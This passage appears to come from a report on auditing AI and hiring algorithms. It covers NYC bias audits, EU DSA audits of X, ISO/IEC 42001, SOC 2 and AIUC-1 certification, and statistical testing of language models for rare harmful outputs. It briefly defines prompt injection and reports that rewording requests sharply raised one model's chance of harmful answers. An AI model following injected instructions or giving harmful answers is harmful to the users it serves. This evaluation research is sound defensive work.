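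Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at one employer, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at another. Pooled, it selects 60 of 200 for each sex. The ratio at each employer is 0.5, but the ratio in their shared audit would be 1.

The calculations the city requires are only a minimum, so a careful auditor could look into any of these problems. But Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit they reviewed covered only the groups the law requires.

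### The audits that employers published

New York City keeps no central collection of these audits, so anyone who wants to study them has to find them first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

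A missing report doesn't prove a violation. The employer might not use such software, might give its scores too little weight to come under the law, might still be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the report where the students didn't look. Only the employer knows which explanation applies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study's title is the researchers' term for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

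Some employers seem to have held back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told interviewers for a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then decided not to post it, so the problems those audits found were not disclosed. Lawyers may well have advised against posting, because a low ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a case, while the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day.

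Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found more. They collected 44 reports, containing 116 audits, that employers and vendors had made public by early November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Much of the gap between this figure and the earlier nine in 386 comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one such ratio.

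The audits found differences between groups, and all of the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex. It is much less clear what can be learned from them about a particular employer. About 16% of the reports used invented test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. At least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator, so those scores did not measure the tool. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the top group's ratio is 1. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other employers that use HireVue's tools appeared to share some underlying results.

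Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are unknown, a group's selection rate is lowest if all of them belong to that group and the tool rejected them all, and highest if it selected them all:

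selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

A tool that selected 36 of 200 people in one group (18%) and 50 of 250 in another (20%) would have a published ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown background all belonged to the first group, that group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 14.4% (36 of 250, if none of the 50 were selected) to 34.4% (86 of 250, if all were). The ratio could then be as low as 0.72 or as high as 1.72. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might actually be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

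### Who checks the audits

An employer's failure to publish or an auditor's poor work would matter less if the city checked for either. Vilda Vera Mayuga, the head of the city agency, told a council committee in June 2025 that her agency "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

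Six months later the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement ineffective. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the city agency found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. If all of those were real, the agency had caught no more than about 6% of them. The paper also reports that the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's public hotline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are obeying the law.

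In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, carries out these audits, report that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Problems of this kind don't show how many applicants lost a job to a biased tool. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to investigate the potential violations fully, to look for others without waiting for complaints, or to find out why it received so few complaints.

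### A narrow audit described as a broad one

Companies have a reason to make an audit sound more thorough than it was. HireVue, which sells software for interviewing and assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its work in 2020, before New York required such audits. ORCAA examined only HireVue's ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected that it had not examined the products that had drawn the most criticism, including those that analysed applicants' faces. Even if ORCAA was right about the assessments it examined, its conclusion could mislead an applicant who took a different one.

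Audits under New York's law have led to similar claims. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor saying its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, which used only test data, came with a dashboard that marked every result green. The law requires only figures, not a pass or fail result, so vendors and auditors can add their own conclusions.

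### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires much broader audits. Very large online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they are complying with their duties under the Act (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). Some duties are simple, such as giving the authorities a point of contact. A much broader one, the European Ombudsman notes, is to assess the risks that their services pose to elections, fundamental rights and the protection of minors, among other things.

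Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 platforms published audits in the first round, and only Wikipedia's contained no negative conclusions. In the second round, in late 2025, 19 platforms received negative opinions overall, and only Stripchat and Snapchat did better. But one failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, and the first audit of X (formerly Twitter) lists 78 duties, so it is hard to tell from the overall opinion how serious the failures were.

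Conclusions on individual duties were much more favorable. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) reports that 72% of opinions were positive in the first round and 79% in the second, while negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, describes this as steady improvement. That may be partly right, but the report's three categories (positive, positive with comments, and negative) add up to 100% in both years, so they seem to leave out duties on which an auditor gave no opinion. If an auditor declines to judge a duty that failed the year before, the negative share falls even if the platform has fixed nothing.

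Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that the European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, advises its members to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the European Commission is already investigating. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Auditors who follow this advice give no conclusion on matters where the regulator has already found reason for suspicion. In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their duties to assess and reduce risks.

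Where auditors did give an opinion on these duties, they mostly checked paperwork, such as whether the platform had a documented process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, a platform must assess the risks before it launches a feature that could have a critical impact on them. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies for deciding when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed. That would have required judging how dangerous the feature was, and the law gives auditors no benchmark for it.

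Even on a narrower duty, auditors could reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked eight platforms' compliance with the rules on influencers' advertising. All eight passed, although the auditors understood the duty differently and some tested compliance more rigorously than others.

### X's audit and the Commission's decision

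X's audit allows a better test because a regulator later examined some of the same duties in detail. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The consultancy FTI had audited X the year before (X, 2024, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*). The table compares FTI's summary with the *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025).

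| Duty | FTI's summary, August 2024 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not to deceive users through design (Article 25(1)) | Controls against deceptive design are insufficient; no mention of the paid checkmark as deceptive | Broken: the paid "verified" checkmark deceives users |
| To keep a public, searchable archive of advertisements (Article 39) | X complies, but users may find the archive impractical to search | Broken: the archive is neither properly searchable nor reliable |
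| To give researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Discusses only requests that come through regulators, and none had come | Broken: among the objections were narrow eligibility rules and a ban on collecting data independently |

FTI caught the first failing only in general terms. It found that X had no established process for spotting manipulative design, which was a fair warning, but its summary did not identify the checkmark as the problem. FTI missed most of the second failing, and its summary does not mention the third.

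The audit also came too late to be an early warning, and FTI had unusually good clues about where to look. The Commission had opened its case in December 2023, three months before FTI started work, and it sent X its preliminary findings on all three duties in July 2024, during the audit.

The advertising archive is the most telling of the three, because it was within the audit's scope and the evidence was not hard to get. The archive must include the content of each advertisement, and FTI stated in its summary that X complied. The Commission found that the archive held a link instead of the content and did not keep information for the required year after an advertisement last ran. It also cited a French researcher who had collected advertisements shown to 151 users in France. The researcher searched the archive for 250 of these, chosen at random, and found only 58%. If that figure is typical,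 an auditor who looked up ten advertisements would have had a 99.6% chance of finding at least one missing. X disputed the French study and cited others that it said supported the archive, but the Commission thought the French study had a better method and a larger sample.

FTI had noticed some of the problems. In passages of its report that the European Commission quotes, the auditors called the search results "overly challenging for the average user". They also tried the API, which other programs are supposed to use to fetch the data, and got an error message. The auditors still concluded in their summary that X complied, and X later cited the audit's conclusions in its defence.

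FTI was stricter than its peers. It ignored the industry's advice about duties under investigation and, according to Albert, was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on a platform's handling of risks. The Commission had not yet decided whether X had broken those duties when it fined X, so the fine neither confirms nor refutes FTI's criticisms on them. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. X hired another firm, BDO, for the second year's audit. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, and its *Independent Service Auditor’s Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating.

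### Records that others can use

The best defence of these audits is that they leave a record that someone with more power or time than the auditor can use. The Commission used FTI's remarks about the archive as evidence against X, even though FTI had passed it. Unlike an auditor, the Commission could then set deadlines for changes. It gave X 90 working days to fix the archive and researchers' access to data, and 60 to say what it would do about the checkmark, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

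New York's law has also been useful because it made employers publish figures. Without them, Gerchick and colleagues could not have found the low ratios, the random test data and the missing applicants. Rejected applicants remain free to sue, and they can use a published ratio as a starting point for a claim. The law may also have changed what some employers do. *Null Compliance* reports that one company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. Whether that helped applicants depends on how the company chooses people now, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

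This defence is stronger for the European audits than for New York's. The Commission can demand more information from a platform, run its own tests and impose large fines, so an auditor's passing remark can become part of a case. New York's enforcement agency mostly waits for complaints, and an employer can avoid creating an embarrassing public record by not publishing its audit. Some employers and auditors also replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy still had the previous year's figures.

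## What a certificate of good AI management shows

The audits required in New York and Europe produce figures or conclusions about a particular tool or platform. Many companies instead seek a certificate for how they manage AI in general. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for building or using AI. How much a certificate shows about the systems themselves depends on how often good procedures produce good systems, and on whether the certifier would notice bad procedures.

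### From scope to certificate

Suppose a software company sells a hiring tool and a customer-service chatbot. The company decides what the certificate will cover. If it chooses only the chatbot, the auditors don't examine how it builds the hiring tool. The company's name is on the certificate either way, so a customer has to read the scope to learn whether the hiring tool was included.

The company then assesses the risks of the AI within that scope, including how it could affect people, and chooses controls for those risks. ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls to consider, such as recording where training data came from and testing a system before release. The company can leave one out if it explains why.

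Next, an outside certification body examines the company in two stages. In the first, its auditors read the documents and decide whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and look at records to check whether people follow the documented procedures. If the chatbot team is supposed to test every release for false answers, the auditors pick some releases and ask for the test results. The company has to fix any serious gap before it gets the certificate, but a credible plan to fix a minor one is enough. The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit, and they reassess the whole system before the certificate expires.

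Auditors check only a sample of records, so they can miss procedures that staff often ignore. If a team skipped testing for four of its 40 releases, auditors who pick five releases at random have a 57% chance of picking none of those four.

Complete files show only that somebody ran the tests. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company set its own criteria and does not limit the share of false answers. In principle, a chatbot that gives wrong refund advice in one conversation out of ten could be within scope, properly documented and certified.

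### Requirements for certifiers

Certification bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. According to ISO (2025), it adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to recognise. The general standard already bars certifiers from consulting on a management system they certify and requires someone other than the auditors to make the final decision on the certificate.

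ISO/IEC 42006 mainly adds requirements about expertise. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that it sets specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff because the market is new. The standard addresses the challenges AI raises in ethics, data quality, risk and transparency, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). An auditor who understands these subjects is more likely to notice a poor test plan, but the auditor still examines the company's management and may never run the chatbot.

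Certification started before these rules were ready. Sensiba, an audit firm, says the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, ten months before ISO published the new standard.

### SOC 2 reports and tests of AI agents

Business customers of US software companies often ask for a SOC 2 report instead. For this report, an accounting firm examines the company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. In a Type 1 report, the accountants give an opinion on whether the company described its controls fairly and designed them suitably as of one date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

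A customer can learn more from a SOC 2 Type 2 report than from a certificate because the report lists the accountants' tests and any exceptions they found. But SOC 2 was not designed for AI, so a company might control access to its chatbot's servers perfectly while the chatbot gives customers bad advice.

In October 2026 the AICPA began to address this gap. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA has partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) on what the two organizations call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

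The important addition in AIUC-1 is repeated attempts to make the agent fail. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC-1 requires these attacks every quarter, along with a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. Fieldguide, which makes AI software for auditors, earned the certificate in May 2026. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reported that the process involves thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents. KPMG (2026) says one of its platforms went through more than 900 technical tests, including some for invented facts and others for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

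| Document | What the assessor examines | When |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether procedures meet the standard and staff follow them | Yearly visits, with a full reassessment every three years |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | How the company describes and designs its controls | One date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The same, and whether the controls worked | A period, often three to twelve months |
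| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls, and how the agent behaves under attack | Controls yearly, attacks at least quarterly |

AIUC-1 is clearly better for judging an agent's behaviour because it involves repeated testing, although testing has limits. A certificate can still be narrow in scope. KPMG's, for example, covers only one of the firm's AI platforms, aIQ Capture. AIUC also sells insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to find faults that could lead to claims, but it also benefits if its certificate is popular.

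### Who assesses high-risk systems in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) must have the system assessed before putting it on the market. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace this assessment. In some cases a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved for the purpose, must do the assessment, but in many others the provider does it alone.

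The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the amendments and new dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| High-risk system | Assessor | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards or specifications and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
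| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law for that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The provider of a program that ranks job applicants or decides who gets benefits needs no outside assessor. The provider checks its own quality management system against the Act and examines its own technical documentation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. Authorities can investigate afterwards. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems if it finds that self-assessment isn't preventing enough harm, taking into account whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

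A provider of a biometric system must use an outside assessor, called a notified body, if no official standards or specifications exist. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) said in July that the new dates would give the standards committee time to publish the standards. Once it does, a provider that follows them in full can choose to assess itself instead.

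When a notified body is involved, it examines the provider's quality management and the technical documentation for the system. It can also ask for more tests, or run its own if the provider's are not good enough. This is a stronger check than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit because the body must reach a conclusion about a particular system.

Many existing systems may go unassessed for years. The rules for the first two groups were due to apply in August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system already on the market when the new dates arrive is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2027 indefinitely without an assessment under the Act, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

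### Good reports on controls, wrong accounts

The closest measured evidence on whether checking an organization's procedures predicts bad results comes from company accounts. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to report each year on their internal controls, and many must also have an auditor examine those controls. Companies must disclose any material weakness, which is a gap serious enough that the controls might well fail to stop a material misstatement.

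In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies that later restated their accounts and could be identified as having had weak controls when they made the original errors. Only 32.4% of these companies had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports published with the incorrect accounts. The rest had reported that their controls were effective, and the share that disclosed a weakness fell over time.

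Incentives appear to have influenced whether companies disclosed weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. Larger companies and clients of the largest audit firms were also less likely to report one. Companies were more likely to report one if their auditor had put in more effort or if they had recently changed auditors or managers.

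The study includes only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong, so the 32.4% figure is not a detection rate for all weak controls. Suppose 200 companies have a material weakness and half of them report it. Those that report it check their figures more carefully, so ten of them later restate, compared with 21 of the others. Of the 31 companies that restate, 32% had reported their weakness, although the share among all 200 was 50%. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to weak controls that never lead to a restatement.

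Rice and Weber later studied, with Biyu Wu, what happened to companies that had warned of weak controls. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises the results. Of 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak. If the other 211 really had sound controls, 30% of the companies with weaknesses had reported them beforehand, which is close to the earlier figure.

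The companies that gave a warning generally fared worse. The SEC was about 6% more likely to act against them, and they were 5 to 10% more likely to face class-action lawsuits and 15 to 26% more likely to see a top executive leave. The researchers accounted for the size and length of the misstatement, among other things, but companies that disclose may still differ in unmeasured ways. One likely explanation is that executives who have disclosed a weakness cannot later say they didn't know about it. If certifiers' findings about AI were published, developers might have a similar reason to keep problems out of those findings.

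In China, mandatory audits of internal controls seem to have helped some companies and harmed others. The government introduced the requirement in stages, so Lennox and Wu could track changes as it reached different companies. It led auditors to make fewer corrections. Where corrections fell, material misstatements in the published accounts rose, which suggests that auditors were missing errors, not that better controls had left fewer to correct.

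Lennox and Wu argue that the duty to disclose weaknesses publicly worsened conflicts between auditors and their clients, making auditors less likely to find errors. Among clients whose corrections did not fall, material misstatements became significantly less common after control audits began, which is evidence that control audits can help when they do not interfere with checking the accounts. The harm and the benefit cancelled out, so financial reporting did not improve on average.

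These results probably overstate how well an audit of AI management would find weak controls. The financial auditors were also examining the accounts that the controls were meant to protect, so a wrong figure could lead them to a weak control. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may have no independent test of the chatbot's answers that could reveal a weak control in the same way.

### The allegations against Delve

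A certificate or report shows even less if nobody did the testing behind it. In March 2026, an anonymous source accused Delve, a US startup that helps companies obtain such documents, of producing false evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved reports without proper checks (DeepDelver, 2026). The accusations concern SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an information-security standard with a certification process much like that of ISO/IEC 42001.

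Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. The company attributes similarities between reports to standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which treats the allegations as proven, says that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and contained the same typo. It also says that the startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed, but neither event proves the allegations.

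Templates could explain much of the identical wording, since many small software companies use the same cloud services and similar controls. The more serious accusation is that conclusions were written before an auditor had tested anything, which templates would not explain. A customer comparing two reports might not be able to tell which auditor had done the work. If the documents were flawed, the companies that relied on them might bear the legal consequences, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

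### Why procedures might still prevent errors

Defenders of management-system certificates can reply that testing finds a system's current errors, while good procedures prevent future ones. This matters for software that changes often. Suppose a company updates its chatbot 20 times a year and each update has a 10% chance of adding a serious error, for an average of two new errors a year. An outsider who tests the chatbot every January would not find an error introduced in February until the next January. If staff tested every update before release and caught 70% of the errors, an average of only 0.6 a year would reach customers.

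Staff under pressure may skip those tests unless they know somebody will ask for the records. If so, the certifier helps prevent 1.4 serious errors a year without finding any. Counting the errors in certifiers' reports would miss this benefit, just as counting exposed frauds misses the frauds that financial audits deter.

Procedures can also deal with errors that no test of the software would reveal. In the earlier example, a benefits office misused a score to stop payments. A rule requiring caseworkers to record a call before stopping a payment could have prevented the harm, and an auditor could check the call records.

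The argument is convincing only if the procedures are both good and consistently followed. If the chatbot team's tests catch 10% of serious errors instead of 70%, 1.8 errors a year reach customers, even though the team's files are just as complete. To detect this difference, a certifier has to judge the tests themselves, for example by planting known errors and counting how many the team finds.

Comparing AI incidents at certified and uncertified organisations would be more direct, but it is difficult to do fairly. Careful organisations may be more likely to seek a certificate, so they might have fewer incidents even if certification changed nothing. They may also keep better records and so appear to have more. An incident counts against the certificate only if it involves a system the certificate covers.

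Serious incidents may also be too rare for a small study to show whether certification reduces them. If 1% of uncertified companies had one each year and certification halved that rate, a one-year study would need about 4,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Accredited certification is little more than two years old, so no company has yet completed a full three-year cycle.

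## What testing a system's outputs can and cannot reveal

An auditor can test how a system behaves, and not just how a company manages it, by giving the system inputs and examining its outputs. Output testing needs no access to source code, so outsiders can use it on software whose owner keeps the code secret. It works for a benefits calculator and for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. But the result depends on which inputs the auditor chose, what counted as a correct answer and whether the system behaves the same way outside the test.

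### From a set of inputs to an error rate

Suppose an auditor is testing a program that calculates benefit payments. The auditor invents 1,000 claims, half from employees and half from self-employed people, and runs them through the program. The auditor also works out each payment by hand from the official rules and uses the results as the correct answers. The program gets 30 claims wrong, including 25 from self-employed people. Its error rate is 3% overall, 5% for the self-employed and 1% for employees.

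The auditor then has to estimate how often the program makes mistakes in real use. Allowing for chance, the true rate for claims like these could be anywhere from about 2% to 4%. The mix of claims can matter more than chance. If only 10% of real claimants are self-employed, the program gets about 1.4% of real claims wrong, less than half the rate in the test. And if the auditor misread a rule in the same way as the programmer, the auditor will count wrong payments as correct.

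Language models are harder to test. Many questions have no single correct answer, so a person or another model has to judge each reply. The wording of replies is also partly random, so a model can answer a question safely 1,000 times and harmfully the next time.

### Failures too rare to find by chance

Suppose a system fails once in every 100,000 uses. The sample-size formula that auditors can use for invoices applies here too:

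n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

If a system fails once in every 100,000 uses on average, an auditor who runs 1,000 random tests has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The auditor needs about 300,000 tests to raise that chance to 95%. If people use the system 10 million times a day, it fails about 100 times a day.

Running 300,000 tests may be easy, but judging the answers would take a person 5,000 hours at a minute each. A second model can judge them instead, but it will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag about 300 harmless answers, along with whichever of the three expected real failures it catches. A person could reread all the flagged answers in a day, but that would not uncover any failures the second model missed.

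Auditors also cannot estimate a failure rate precisely from a single failure. One failure in 300,000 tests gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 12 million to 1 in 54,000 for the true rate.

Targeted search can find errors far more quickly than random testing. Suppose the benefits program miscalculates payments for people born on 29 February, about one claimant in 1,461. Random testing would need about 4,400 claims to have a 95% chance of including one of them, while an auditor who thinks of leap years needs only one claim.

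However, a targeted search doesn't show how often a failure happens in real use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives rough frequencies for bad behaviour its researchers found, but advises caution in interpreting them because the search deliberately targeted failures. An auditor can also search in the wrong place, or find a failure so unusual that no user would ever encounter it.

Other methods estimate the rate from near failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats random sampling as infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one answer in ten comes some way towards being harmful, one in ten of those comes closer, and so on for six steps, the chance of a harmful answer is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. An auditor could estimate each step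 from a few hundred samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a related idea, repeatedly shifting their sampling towards half-written answers that look likely to end in the rare event.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it. They sampled answers from the unsafe version, then gave each harmful answer a weight according to how likely the original model was to produce it:

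estimated risk = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × (probability under original ÷ probability under unsafe version)

For example, if 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimated risk is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate risks of about that size from 500 samples, and their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing. But it requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which an outside auditor may not have.

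They also measured how much a single try can miss by giving 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, safety-trained models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 randomly varied tries at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Wording also made a large difference. One request had about a one-in-8-million chance of getting a harmful answer from this model, but the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings had a 28% chance. A low risk for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when another user words the same request differently.

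Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that no test has yet produced. They estimate each test query's chance of getting a harmful answer, look at how the highest chances rise as the number of queries grows, and extend the trend. It roughly follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

Q(n) is the chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest of *n* queries, and the researchers fit *C* and *k* to the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100 chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q has halved from 4 to 2. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 has a 10% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 has a 32% chance. A company could forecast these risks even if none of its 1,000 test queries had produced a harmful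 answer.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is imprecise but useful for deciding whether to release a model. About a third of the forecasts in their wider set of misuse forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. Most of these forecasts estimated the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful text, because estimating the chance of every possible harmful answer takes much more computation. The method also relies on future queries resembling the test queries, so it can't predict what happens when attackers change tactics.

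### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

An auditor can have plenty of test cases and still check them against the wrong answer. US health systems use software to choose patients for programs that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used example at a large academic hospital. The software scored each patient. The hospital automatically put forward those in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

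The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, and found that Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that put patients forward automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

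The software ranked Black patients too low because less money was spent on their care, $1,801 a year less than for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

Testing a program's predictions against cost cannot reveal that it ranks equally ill patients differently. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $8,200 because the second has trouble getting to a clinic. If the program predicts both figures exactly, an auditor who checks it against cost will find no errors, yet it ranks the second patient lower.

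Comparing selection rates, as New York's bias audits do, would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those with scores high enough to be put forward automatically, so the software selected them at a higher rate than White patients. The impact ratio for White patients works out at about 0.63, so they would have appeared to be the disadvantaged group. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list, replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

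The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. So output testing can find a serious error and help fix it, but in this case the testers needed medical records and a reason to check something the software was not built to predict. An auditor asked only to verify the manufacturer's accuracy figures would not have had the records or a reason to make that check.

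### One model in different hospitals

Even a sensible test may not predict how a system performs somewhere else. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, offers hospitals a model that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

Researchers often judge such models by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan and got 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than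 claimed*.

At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged only 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), missing 1,709 of 2,552. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

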